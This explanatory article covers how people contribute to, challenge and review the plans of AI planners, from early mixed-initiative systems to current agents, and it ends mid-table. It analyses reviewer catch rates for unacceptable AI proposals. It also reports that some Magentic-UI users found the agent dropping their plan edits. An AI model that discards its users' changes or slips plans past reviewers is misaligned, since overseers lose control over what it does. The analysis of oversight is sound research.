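# Human Input to AI Planners: Submitting Ideas, Challenging Proposals, and Whether People Can Keep AI Plans Within Acceptable Bounds

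## What does it mean for people to have a say in an AI's plans?

Human input to AI planners covers the ways people contribute to, question, approve or refuse the plans that AI systems draw up. An AI planner is an AI system that turns a goal into a proposed course of action, whether or not the system also carries it out. Examples include a chatbot that drafts a research programme and a coding agent that works out which files to change and then changes them. A proposal is anything such a system puts forward before it takes effect, whether a whole plan, an idea or a single action such as deleting a folder. An input channel is any arrangement that lets people add to, question, choose among or refuse the planner's proposals, such as a comment box or a committee with a veto.

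Acceptable bounds are the set of plans that the people responsible would permit if they understood what the plans would do. An official can sign a plan without understanding its effects, and the signature does not bring that plan within bounds, so nobody can determine the bounds from a record of past approvals. The definition also leaves open who "the people responsible" are, which is often disputed in public matters.

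Suppose a town on a river asks an AI planner for a flood-defence plan. The planner proposes an embankment that would require pulling down a street of houses. An engineer suggests a wetland upstream, where flood water could spread out before it reaches the town. A resident objects to the loss of the street. The engineer needs someone to work the wetland into the plan and check whether it would hold enough water. The resident does not need to offer an alternative, because the objection is a reason to refuse or redraw the plan.

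### Four points of entry

People can have a say before planning begins by setting goals and limits. The town council might ask for protection against a once-in-a-century flood, within a fixed budget. Intervening takes the least effort at this stage, but the goals and limits only cover what somebody thought of and managed to write down. If nobody wrote "demolish no homes", the embankment could require demolishing homes and still satisfy every limit the council set.

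During planning, people can contribute ideas, as the engineer does with the wetland. Once the planner has finished, they can challenge a proposal, as the resident does, or choose among several, as the council would by voting between the embankment and the wetland. Finally, people can stop a plan while it is being carried out, but this works only for steps that aren't yet complete. The town can abandon a half-built embankment, for example, but it can't get back a street that has already been demolished.

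*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer, in order of increasing agent autonomy. The paper illustrates the levels with a user who asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator does the long-term planning and the agent only assists, for instance by suggesting search queries. A collaborator gets a draft plan from the agent, edits the steps directly, keeps some of the tasks and can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant also sees a plan, but asks for changes and waits while the agent regenerates it. The consultant can pause the agent, but may not be able to take control from it or edit its output freely.

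Roles don't correspond one to one with points of entry, because a role is a standing relationship and a point of entry is a moment. A collaborator, for example, can enter at all four points. But a person's power at a given point of entry can depend on her role. As a collaborator, the engineer types the wetland into the plan herself. As a consultant, she asks for it and then has to check what the planner made of her request, so uptake, the degree to which a human contribution changes the resulting plan, depends partly on the planner.

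Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can build a very capable agent that still has to consult its user before each action. So making a planner more capable does not by itself remove people's say over its plans, though it is harder to know whether people can use that say well against such a planner.

### Influence and bounding

"Having a say" can mean two things, and either can happen without the other. Human input has influence when it changes the plan, and it bounds the planner when unacceptable plans do not get through.

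Suppose the planner adds the wetland and moves the embankment, and the street survives. The engineer and the resident have both influenced the plan, probably for the better. But if the new layout also sends flood water into a village downstream, and nobody notices, their input has failed to bound the planner. A council that can only accept or refuse plans does bound the planner if it reliably refuses every plan that would flood the village, even though it contributes no ideas.

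Influence and bounding also require different evidence. A study showing that plans improve on average after people comment on them provides evidence about influence. Evidence about bounding must cover the worst plans that get past reviewers, because the average can improve even if those plans don't.

### Catch rate and false refusal rate

Two rates measure how well a reviewer (a person asked to judge a proposal) keeps an AI's plans within acceptable bounds. The catch rate is the share of unacceptable proposals the reviewer refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of acceptable ones they refuse.

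Take 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are unacceptable. The reviewer has a catch rate of 75% and a false refusal rate of 10%.

| | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 15 | 98 | 113 |
| Accepted | 5 | 882 | 887 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Review reduces the share of unacceptable proposals from 2% to about 0.56%, or 5 of the 887 that the reviewer accepts. But the reviewer also refuses 98 good proposals. Only 15 of its 113 refusals, about 13%, are of unacceptable proposals, so a planner's owner who looks through the refusals will mostly find mistakes and may conclude that the reviewer is a nuisance.

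The general rule is simplest in odds, the ratio of unacceptable to acceptable proposals:

odds after review = odds before review × (1 − catch rate) / (1 − false refusal rate)

Here that gives 20/980 × 0.25/0.90 = 5/882. Refusing many proposals therefore doesn't by itself lower the share that are unacceptable. A reviewer who refuses a random tenth of proposals has a catch rate of 10% and a false refusal rate of 10%, so the fraction in the formula equals 1. On average, 18 of the 900 approved proposals are unacceptable, which is still 2%. Human reviewers have a known tendency towards the other extreme, rubber-stamping, where they approve almost everything regardless of its merits.

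Whether 0.56% is good enough depends on what the five proposals would do. If they overspend slightly, the town can live with them. If any one of them would drown the village, the chance that none gets through matters more than the share. Treating each judgement as independent, which is a simplification, a reviewer who catches 75% of unacceptable proposals has a 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, chance of stopping all 20. For a 90% chance of stopping all 20, the reviewer would have to catch about 99.5% of them. With 10,000 proposals and the same rates, 50 unacceptable ones would get through instead of 5.

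Both rates depend on the reviewer and the mix of proposals. A council that spots every plan to demolish houses might miss errors in the hydrology, and its catch rate would fall if the planner began to make more of them. The catch rate is also hard to measure in ordinary use, because nothing distinguishes the five unacceptable proposals that pass from the 882 good ones around them. An experimenter can measure it by planting proposals known to be bad and counting how many the reviewer refuses.

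### From the Advice Taker to the Mars rovers

The hope that people could steer a program by telling it things is nearly as old as AI research. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed a program called the Advice Taker. An MIT progress report by McCarthy and Minsky described it as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. An imperative sentence gives an order, such as "build the wall here". A declarative sentence states a fact, such as "the meadow upstream floods every spring", and the program works out what follows from it. Much of what an engineer or a resident knows about a town consists of facts like this.

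In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed that people would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and perform the evaluations, while computers would do the routine work in between. People would also step in when something very unlikely happened. As informal evidence, he tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable units. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate.

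Licklider did not expect the arrangement to last. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of what it does. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not be able to do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. That left perhaps 15 years to use the partnership, though he added that it might be 10 or 500.

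By the 1990s researchers had working planners that shared the job with a person, an approach they called mixed-initiative planning. In *TRAINS-95*, Ferguson, Allen and Miller (1996) define it as planning in which the system and the human take part in the dialogue as rough equals and each does what it does best. Their system helped a "manager" route trains between North American cities by speech, typing or mouse. In one session the manager asks to send the trains from Chicago to Detroit. The system draws a route through Toledo and reports that bad weather there will add five hours, and the manager accepts the delay. When the system later draws a route through Cincinnati and reports construction delays, the manager redirects the train through Charleston and Buffalo.

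Each exchange follows a four-step cycle in which the participants settle on a goal, gather constraints, produce a solution as soon as they can, and then criticise, correct or accept it. Ferguson and colleagues compare the deliberately early solution to the straw man that a committee puts on the table so that members have something definite to attack. In an hour of conversation between people solving problems together, they found slightly more utterances evaluating and comparing options (25%) than suggesting courses of action (23%). A person who rejects a plan may never say why, so the planner has to guess what to change.

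In a test with 16 students who had watched only a two-minute training video, 73 of 80 sessions ended with a completed set of routes. The researchers call the task very simple, and they had deliberately weakened the route planner so that people would have to step in. They measured whether people finished, how long they took and how fast the routes were. This is decent evidence that novices could influence a planner, but it provides no evidence about whether they would have refused a dangerous plan.

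Safety was a much larger concern for MAPGEN, which NASA used to plan the daily activities of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity after they landed in January 2004. Scientists requested more observations than a rover could make in a day, and staff had to turn the requests into a schedule that obeyed the flight rules for operating the rover safely. One such rule might forbid moving the arm while the rover drives. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues explain in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* that the software enforced the rules continuously. When the operator dragged an activity to a new time, MAPGEN kept it within the permitted range and shifted whatever depended on it. The operator then took the finished plan to an approval meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticised it. The designers hoped they would usually accept it with small changes.

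MAPGEN could also plan the whole day automatically. This function worked well, and its plans included close to the largest possible number of observations, yet operators rarely used it. The plans had no intuitive structure, so operators struggled to explain them at the approval meeting, and they often ignored preferences that nobody had encoded. Operators mostly added requests a few at a time and made sure they understood each step. Knowing that the plan could be challenged at the meeting thus changed how they worked with the planner. I think this is the most useful lesson of the early systems, though the effect depended on people at the meeting actually asking questions.

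Scientists could not enter all their preferences. They could require three atmospheric images to be between thirty minutes and six hours apart, but they could not ask for the widest spacing possible. When MAPGEN could not fit an activity into a plan, it listed the conflicting constraints, sometimes hundreds of them, and only the developers used these lists while building plans. Bresina and colleagues say their clearest lesson was the need for better explanations. Users also wanted to know about trade-offs, such as what they would have to drop for the rover to drive further.

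Mission staff estimated that MAPGEN increased the science from the rovers by 20% to 40%, according to a NASA announcement that SpaceNews carried. The tool's developers relayed this estimate, which concerns the value of the plans rather than their safety. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* reports that ground staff were still planning with MAPGEN more than two years into the mission.

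The same line of work now includes language models. In December 2025 the Perseverance rover made two drives, of 210 and 246 metres, along routes that Anthropic's Claude models had planned from orbital images and terrain data. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the rover for NASA, describes the route in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) as created without the input of human route planners. That description fits the drafting of the route better than the whole process. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving, then reviewed its routes and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, the rover drivers split the route more precisely because ground-level photographs, which the model had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side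 more clearly.

The engineers also ran the commands through a simulation of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before they sent anything to Mars. Doing all this in advance mattered because a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, which made the fourth point of entry, stopping execution, close to useless. The changes to the route are a small but real case of influence. We can't estimate from two successful drives how often the engineers would catch an unacceptable route, since neither account mentions one.

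## How do people put ideas into an AI planner's work, and do the ideas help?

Some AI planners take no human input while they work. *Position* (2026), a paper about AI agents in scientific teams, describes early "AI scientist" systems that come up with ideas, run experiments and write the manuscript. A person supplies the research question and evaluates the result. If the flood planner worked this way, the engineer would have to mention the wetland before planning began or wait until the plan was finished.

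Other designs let people contribute partway through the process, either by editing the plan or by adding ideas to a search the planner is running.

### Editing the plan itself

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts the plan inside the document where a researcher already keeps her project notes. She highlights a question, such as how AI agents could ask people for feedback, and the agent offers several plans for investigating it. The plan she picks becomes a list of steps in her document. She can reword, add or delete steps as she would in any bulleted list, and assign each step to the agent or to herself. She might assign the search for papers to the agent and draw connections between the papers herself.

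When the plan runs, the agent waits for her to do each step she has assigned to herself. She can open a step that the agent has finished, remove irrelevant papers, add ones it missed and rerun the later steps with the corrected list. If she changes a step so much that the later ones no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces them automatically. Participants in the tests sometimes wanted the old steps back because the results of those steps were still useful. Feng and colleagues suggest letting plans branch so that a user could keep both versions.

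*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a Microsoft prototype whose agents browse the web, run code and handle files. The prototype too shows the user a list of steps in plain English. Suppose someone asks for a charger for her Surface laptop and the plan is to look on Amazon. If she knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger, she can rewrite the step, type a comment or ask for a new plan. The lead agent then updates the plan for her to review. She can repeat this as often as she likes, and nothing runs until she accepts a plan. If the lead agent later makes a new plan, she has to approve that one too.

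The user controls whether a plan runs, but the lead agent rewrites the plan around her edits and can drop some of them. Twelve people tried the system on small tasks such as ordering a pizza. Four said it followed plans faithfully, while three were disappointed that it hadn't integrated their changes. One of these three said it seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Twelve people are too few to estimate how often the system drops users' edits.

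Coding agents usually have a simpler version of the same step. In the plan mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent reads the code and drafts a plan, but it doesn't edit the code until the user approves. The user can also send the plan back with comments. The plan and comments stay in the conversation, so the model can refer to them as it works. The software doesn't force later edits to follow the approved plan, so the user has to compare the changed code with it. A user who approves every plan unchanged adds no ideas at this step.

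In *MathCoPilot* (2026), AI agents suggest several strategies for proving a statement. A mathematician can edit, merge or discard them, and then selects one to develop into a "proof blueprint", an editable map of the claims that make up the proof. She can hand any single claim to a proving agent. The designers leave the choice of strategy to her because they think it is the decision that depends most on mathematical taste.

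### Adding ideas to a search

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that generates research hypotheses. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language, along with any constraints and the qualities she wants in a solution. She can also suggest her own hypotheses, refine the system's and comment by chat. Software agents write hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in a tournament. Each comparison raises the winner's Elo rating, the kind used in chess, and lowers the loser's. Another agent revises hypotheses, and the tournament continues.

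Constraints shape this system's output more reliably than suggestions do. When the team looked for existing drugs that might treat cancer, it restricted the search to 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, which limited everything the system could propose. A scientist's own hypothesis has to win comparisons that the system itself evaluates. If the ranking agent ranks a good idea too low, the idea may barely affect the final list.

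*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that mathematicians can steer throughout a project. The user first discusses the project with a coordinator agent to settle on a research question and a set of goals, which the user formally approves. The coordinator then starts several workstreams, each with its own team of agents pursuing one goal. The user can message the coordinator at any time, and the coordinator asks for help when the work stalls.

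The designers illustrate this with the problem of finding the largest sofa that can get round both left-hand and right-hand corners. The agents' computer search is too slow, so the coordinator asks the user for a better way to rule out possibilities. The user suggests one based on topology, and the coordinator passes it on. A margin note in the final write-up can record that the method came from the user.

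| System | Where the contribution goes | Does it bind the planner? | How can the contributor see its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocoa | Into the plan, which stays in the project document | The agent carries out the edited steps and waits at steps assigned to a person | New results appear under each step |
| Magentic-UI | Into the plan and the stored chat history; users can save plans for reuse | Nothing runs without acceptance, but the lead agent rewrites the plan | The user reviews the new plan, then watches the steps run |
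| Co-Scientist | Into the research goal or the pool of hypotheses | Constraints limit the search; suggested hypotheses have to compete | Hypotheses appear in a ranked list |
| AI co-mathematician | Into the approved goals or messages to the coordinator | Goals define the workstreams; the coordinator decides which other instructions to pass on | Margin notes link claims to their origins |

The effect of a person's ideas is harder to see than the last column suggests. Three of Magentic-UI's users wanted changes to the plan to be more visible. Several of Cocoa's users couldn't tell which parts of their notes the agent had used, and one wasn't sure whether it was using context from her other plans, though it was. A contributor in this position can't tell whether the planner rejected her idea, overlooked it or would have done the same thing without it.

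### Measuring uptake

The AI co-mathematician's margin notes are some evidence that it uses people's ideas, but an agent writes the notes and might have found the same method without help. A better test is to run the planner with and without a person's idea, keep everything else the same, and compare the plans.

Comparing one run with the comment to one run without it isn't enough, because a language model can produce different plans from identical instructions. Suppose the town runs its flood planner 20 times with the engineer's comment and 20 times without it. If the wetland appears in 15 of the plans made with the comment and 2 of those made without, the comment has raised its frequency from 10% to 75%, an uptake of 65 percentage points.

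Many comments don't name a single feature that someone could count. For these, the town needs a measure of the distance between two plans, such as the share of steps that differ. Then:

uptake = average distance between a plan with the comment and a plan without it − average distance between two plans made under the same conditions

Subtracting the second term removes the planner's ordinary variation. This term averages the difference between plans that both had the comment and the difference between plans that both lacked it. If plans with and without the comment differ in 40% of their steps, and plans made under the same conditions differ in 25%, uptake is 15 percentage points.

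The planner might also change its plan merely because somebody commented. A third set of runs, with an irrelevant comment of similar length, would show how much of the change comes from that. Low uptake doesn't prove that the planner ignored the engineer. If it proposes a wetland in 19 runs out of 20 without her comment, the comment can hardly raise that number. The comparison also has to cover what the town would build, because a planner can mention the wetland prominently while leaving the embankment exactly where it was.

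High uptake of comments may even be harmful, because a comment can make a plan worse. To find out whether a comment helped, someone who doesn't know which plans included it would have to score plans made with and without it.

Mozannar and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a language model playing the user. They used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require web searches, reading files and running code. Magentic-UI answered 30.3% correctly by itself. It answered 51.9% correctly with a simulated user that had a human-written solution plan for each question, and 42.6% with one that had no such plan but ran on a stronger model than Magentic-UI's agents.

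The gain of 21.6 percentage points is large, but in the worst case, answers from the simulated user could account for all of it. The simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks, where Magentic-UI had not given one, and inadvertently gave the answer away in about 6% of the remaining tasks. The researchers regard the results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, since real users can step in whenever they like. But real users rarely have a correct solution plan in front of them, so I doubt the bound holds in general.

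Gottweis and colleagues tested whether Co-Scientist could improve on ideas people gave it. Seven biomedical experts posed 15 research problems and offered their best guesses at solutions. As the system refined these guesses, their ratings first rose in line with those of its own hypotheses, then overtook them. Starting from an expert's idea therefore seems to have helped. However, the ratings came from a tournament run by the system itself, and the researchers call the finding preliminary.

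People can also feel that they have more influence without getting better results. In a test of Cocoa, 16 researchers worked on questions from their own projects, once with Cocoa and once with a chatbot built on the same agent. They edited 28 of the 86 plan steps they completed in Cocoa. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 against 3 for the chatbot, but the median rating for general usefulness was 3.5 for both. A sample of 16 could easily miss a modest improvement, but the result suggests that ratings of control are a poor substitute for measuring the quality of the work.

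### When editing helps and when it does damage

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan editing on a larger scale, with 248 people recruited online. Each person used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that is very weak by current standards.

Half the participants in the experiment could edit the assistant's plan before it ran, by adding, deleting, rewording or splitting steps. The other half had to take the plan as it was. Within each half, some participants could check and correct every action during execution, while the others let the assistant work on its own. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

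For each task, everyone started from the same plan. Three of the starting plans had flaws and three were perfect. The researchers scored plans from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the plan covered every requirement with all the necessary details. In the table, each range covers the groups with and without control over execution.

| Task | Starting plan's score | Score after editing | Correct results without editing | Correct results with editing |
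|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10–13% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 72–78% | 66–75% |
| TV repair booking | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 42–44% | 36–52% |
| Alarm setting | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Flight booking | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 91–98% | 90–92% |
| Trip planning | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6–23% | 3–22% |

Editing the plan clearly helped with the currency exchange. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, but the plan put both transactions into one step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. People editing the plan could fix this by splitting the step, and the tutorial had told them about the one-action limit. Even so, only 10% to 13% of them ended up with the correct result.

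Editing did the most damage to the alarm task, in which the user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, except on Thursday, when it should move to 8:00 in the evening. The assistant's plan was already right, and editing reduced the success rate by about 13 percentage points. Scores for the other two perfect plans also fell, partly because a plan that starts with the top score of 5 can't improve. That limit doesn't explain the extra failures in the alarm task. The figures may slightly understate the damage because the researchers excluded four participants who each produced more than three low-quality plans.

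Across all six tasks, editing made no significant difference to the share of correct results. The group with control over both planning and execution did best, at 56%, compared with 54% for the group with control over neither.

Participants had trouble telling which plans needed fixing. On the three flawed plans, at most 27% of any group said they didn't trust the plan to work. One participant found planning "really challenging" and mostly left the default plans alone because they looked fine. Others changed plans that had no flaws.

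A simple calculation shows when open editing is worthwhile. Let q be the share of plans that are flawed, r the rise in the success rate when people edit a flawed plan, and d the fall when they edit a good one. Then:

average gain from editing = q × r − (1 − q) × d

Editing helps on balance when q, the share of plans that are flawed, is greater than d / (r + d). With r at about 0.115, as in the currency task, and d at about 0.135, as in the alarm task, more than 54% of plans would have to be flawed. Averaging over all six tasks raises the threshold to about 70%, though much of the variation between the other tasks may be noise. These thresholds shouldn't be taken as estimates for other planners or for expert users. But as planners improve, q falls, so open editing becomes less worthwhile unless people get better at leaving good plans alone.

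Control over execution was more useful in one case, where the trip plan was perfect but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When participants could check each action, the success rate rose from 3–6% to 22–23%. They may have found it easier to spot a wrong itinerary on the screen than to anticipate how the assistant would interpret a step, though most still missed the mismatch.

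### Do people add value?

Older research on people working with AI also had mixed results. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than the person alone when the person was the stronger of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

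The type of task also mattered. Combinations showed performance losses on decision tasks, such as classifying an image, and did significantly better on creation tasks, such as writing text. This contrast is encouraging for people who want to contribute ideas, but only about a tenth of the results came from creation tasks, and the gain on those tasks alone was not statistically significant. The AI systems in these experiments were also far weaker than current ones.

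Working with a planner involves both types of task. The engineer creates something when she proposes the wetland, whereas an editor of a finished plan mostly decides which steps are wrong. That may be one reason the editors in *Plan-Then-Execute* did so poorly. They saw the plan only when it was complete, and they had no special knowledge of the tasks.

Using AI for creative work can make people's ideas more alike, which is hard to notice when judging one idea at a time. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, some writers of very short stories could get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with, but the stories resembled each other more than those by unaided writers. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reported a similar loss of variety in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* in 2025.

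These experiments gave AI ideas to people, the reverse of what an input channel does. They are still relevant when the planner drafts first, because people then see its ideas before offering their own. If the town publishes the embankment plan and then asks for comments, I expect many of them to be about the embankment. Asking for ideas before anyone sees the draft would probably produce more variety, though some suggestions wouldn't fit the budget or the site.

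People may also have fewer ideas if they hand over the work that produces them. Before building Cocoa, Feng and colleagues interviewed nine doctoral students, who wanted to keep the higher-level reasoning for themselves. One said she got ideas from reading and tinkering. But participants in the 90-minute lab sessions assigned most steps to the agent, partly because they were curious and short of time. Seven of them later used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more of the work for themselves, including strategic decisions, close reading and developing arguments.

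People can also contribute by choosing among an AI's ideas, but it is hard to measure how much their choices help. In Co-Scientist's work on acute myeloid leukaemia, cancer specialists picked five drugs from the system's top 30, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the lab. The lab tested only those five, so we don't know whether five picked at random would have done worse.

The AI co-mathematician provides a clearer example of a person supplying something the system lacked. The mathematician Marc Lackenby gave it the open problem of whether every finite group can be described by a list of rules in which dropping any one rule would make the group infinite. One workstream wrote a proof, but an AI reviewer found a flaw in it. Lackenby read the rejected draft, saw that its strategy was clever and realised how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof, which he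 generalised.

He could do this because the system had kept the failed proof and shown him the reviewer's objection. He also knew the field, and he thinks the system works best for users who do. We can't tell from one case whether the agents would eventually have filled the gap by themselves.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the system with no human input beyond the question. It solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. That was a record in May 2026, and the underlying Gemini model had scored 19%. The researchers credit the difference to parallel workstreams, enforced reviews and the system's tools, though the system probably used more computing power too. Benchmark problems are better defined than open research problems, but if agents keep getting better at correcting each other's work, gaps that need an expert like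 Lackenby to fill will probably become rarer.

In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top chess player, promoted "advanced chess", in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament in which some rivals were grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that people with a good process for working with machines could beat both stronger players and stronger computers. At that time, teams of people and computers could beat the best computers playing alone.

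Chess programs then improved until people had little left to correct. Players in top-level correspondence chess are still allowed to use them, and nearly every game now ends in a draw. A player can still choose an opening or decide where the computer should search more deeply, but overruling its move is more likely to be a mistake than an improvement. Going by the meta-analysis, the same should hold whenever the AI is much stronger than the person working with it.

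But chess has a fixed goal, so nobody needs to tell the program what counts as winning. Magentic-UI's users mostly edited plans to add their own preferences, which is different from spotting a better move. A planner can't work out from general knowledge that a particular user is vegan or has a small budget, although it can ask. The flood planner may one day propose the wetland without the engineer's help, but it will still need to learn from the residents how much they would give up to keep their street.

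## How can a person challenge a plan and get a real answer?

The resident can ask why the plan pulls down her street rather than leaving it standing. Researchers call this a contrastive question because it compares the plan with an alternative. A planner can answer it by working out what the alternative would involve. If she says only that she wants to keep her street, she will learn less, because the planner can reply with a paragraph about the merits of embankments that gives her nothing to check.

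### Why this plan rather than another?

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions about them. All but 11 were "why" questions, and about 90% of the 168 contrasted part of a plan with an alternative. People most often asked why a plan included an action at all (75 questions) or why it used one action rather than another (35).

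The researchers' software turns the question into a constraint, adds it to the original planning problem and runs the planner again. It checks that the new plan obeys the rules of the original problem, then shows the two plans side by side with the differences in colour. The person can ask about either plan and add more constraints.

Suppose the council has a budget of £40 million and will accept at most a 1% chance of flooding in any year. Within those limits the planner looks for the cheapest plan, and its costs include paying the owners of demolished homes. The resident first asks why the street can't stay, then why the planner doesn't use the engineer's wetland. With invented figures, the answers might look like this:

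| | Original plan | Street must stay | Street must stay and plan must use wetland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main works | Embankment | Concrete flood wall | Wetland and lower wall |
| Cost | £30m | £36m | £33m |
| Homes demolished | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of a flood in any year | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Chance of at least one flood in 50 years | 33% | 36% | 39% |

Saving the street with a wall would cost £6 million more than the embankment, or £250,000 per home. The wetland plan would save it for £3 million more but carries as much risk as the council will accept. The resident now knows how much money and risk she is asking the council to take on, but she still has to persuade it that her street is worth both.

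The wetland plan also shows that the planner can miss the cheapest plan. Any plan that satisfies both of her constraints also satisfies the first, so a planner that always found the cheapest plan would have found the £33 million plan when she asked her first question. Real planners often miss better plans in this way. When Krarup and colleagues put randomly generated questions to a planner, many of the questions about harder problems led to better plans than the originals. One constraint cut the length of a plan by a third.

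In the same tests, the planner also failed to find a plan within the time limit for 86 of 840 questions. If the resident gets no plan, she should ask whether the planner proved that no plan could save the street or just ran out of time.

A planner can satisfy a constraint without doing what the person wanted, for example by adding a wetland too small to hold a useful amount of flood water. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a requested action will contribute to the goal. The engineer would do better to specify how much water the wetland must hold.

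In a second study, 20 people used the software to understand a plan for warehouse robots. Half saw the highlighted comparison, and the other half saw the two plans without highlighting. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. Participants rated how well they thought they understood the plan, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed a serious fault. Some also wanted the reasoning behind the plan, such as "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else".

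The comparison includes only effects that the planner's model covers. If the model stops at the town boundary, the table has no row for the village downstream, however many questions the resident asks. Contrastive questions can therefore give her a lot of influence over the plan while doing little to keep it within acceptable bounds.

### Whose model needs correcting?

The resident may also object because her beliefs about the river differ from the planner's model of it. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats an explanation as a set of corrections to the person's model of the situation. Its method searches for the smallest set that would make the planner's plan look best to that person.

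In one example, a robot has to tuck in its arm before it moves, because otherwise it might topple over. Someone who doesn't know this expects the robot to pick up a block, drive across the room and put the block down, so tucking in the arm looks like a wasted step. She only needs to be told that moving requires a tucked arm. The robot must also lower its torso, but tucking the arm does that automatically, so the shortest explanation leaves it out.

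The definition uses the cost of a plan under a particular model. A set of corrections is a complete explanation if:

cost of the planner's plan in the person's corrected model = cost of the cheapest plan in that model

Suppose the resident thinks the riverbank is solid and a flood wall would cost £26 million, less than the £30 million embankment. The planner's model has gravel under the bank, so the wall needs deep foundations and costs £36 million. The resident's assumptions about land prices and rainfall may also differ from the model's, but the gravel alone is enough to make the embankment look cheaper. The shortest explanation is therefore that there is gravel under the bank.

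In one set of tests with a simulated rover, the person's model differed from the planner's in ten places, and one or two corrections were enough. No people took part. The researchers made the "person's" model by randomly deleting parts of the planner's, and assumed the planner knew what this model contained. With real people, the choice of correction also matters. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that several explanations can tie for shortest and that users value some of them more than others.

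All these corrections move the person's model towards the planner's, which is a problem if the planner is wrong. Suppose the resident watched contractors seal the gravel ten years ago, but the planner is using an older survey. Model reconciliation would still produce the explanation about gravel, and if she accepted it, she would replace a true belief with a false one.

The planner's goal can also be wrong. The planner minimises cost, so it values each home at what the town would have to pay for it. The resident may understand this and still think her street is worth more.

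Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the person could negotiate a change to the planner's model, but don't work out how. The planner could run the search in the other direction, starting from the plan the resident prefers and looking for the smallest change to its own model that would make this plan the best one. For the flood wall, the change might be to assume that the gravel doesn't let water through, which an engineer can check by drilling.

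For the wetland plan, the change might be to the goal. The plan costs £3 million more than the embankment and saves 24 homes, so it is the better choice if the council values keeping a home at more than £125,000 above its purchase price. If a flood would cause £50 million of damage, the extra 0.2 percentage points of risk add £100,000 a year in expected damage, or £5 million over 50 years. That raises the threshold to about £333,000 per home. An engineer can check the flood risk, but the council and the residents have to decide how much the street is worth.

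A successful challenge should also have an effect after the conversation ends. The constraints in Krarup and colleagues' system are temporary and leave the planner's model unchanged. If drilling shows that contractors sealed the gravel, somebody has to correct the survey data, or the next plan for that riverbank will repeat the mistake. This may take work, because *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) warns that a system's initial assumptions may be hard to revise when the people affected contest them.

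### Explanations and revisions from a language model

A language-model planner doesn't usually have an explicit model to compare with the resident's. Its assumptions are spread across its training and the text people have given it, but it can still explain or revise a plan on request. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how explanations and revisions affect people's judgement.

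Thirty people recruited online judged plans for a robot that uses two grippers to move balls between rooms. Each person judged two plans from each of four planners and earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones. One planner was a conventional search program whose plans were always correct. The other three used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and half of their plans were correct. One of these three provided explanations with its plans, and another let people choose which of two steps the model would rewrite the plan from.

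| Planner | Plans judged correctly | Trust after the outcome, explanation or revision (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Search program | 88% | 6.27 |
| Language model | 76% | 3.85 |
| Language model with explanations | 88% | No significant difference from the plain language model |
| Language model with revisions | 69% | 4.45 |

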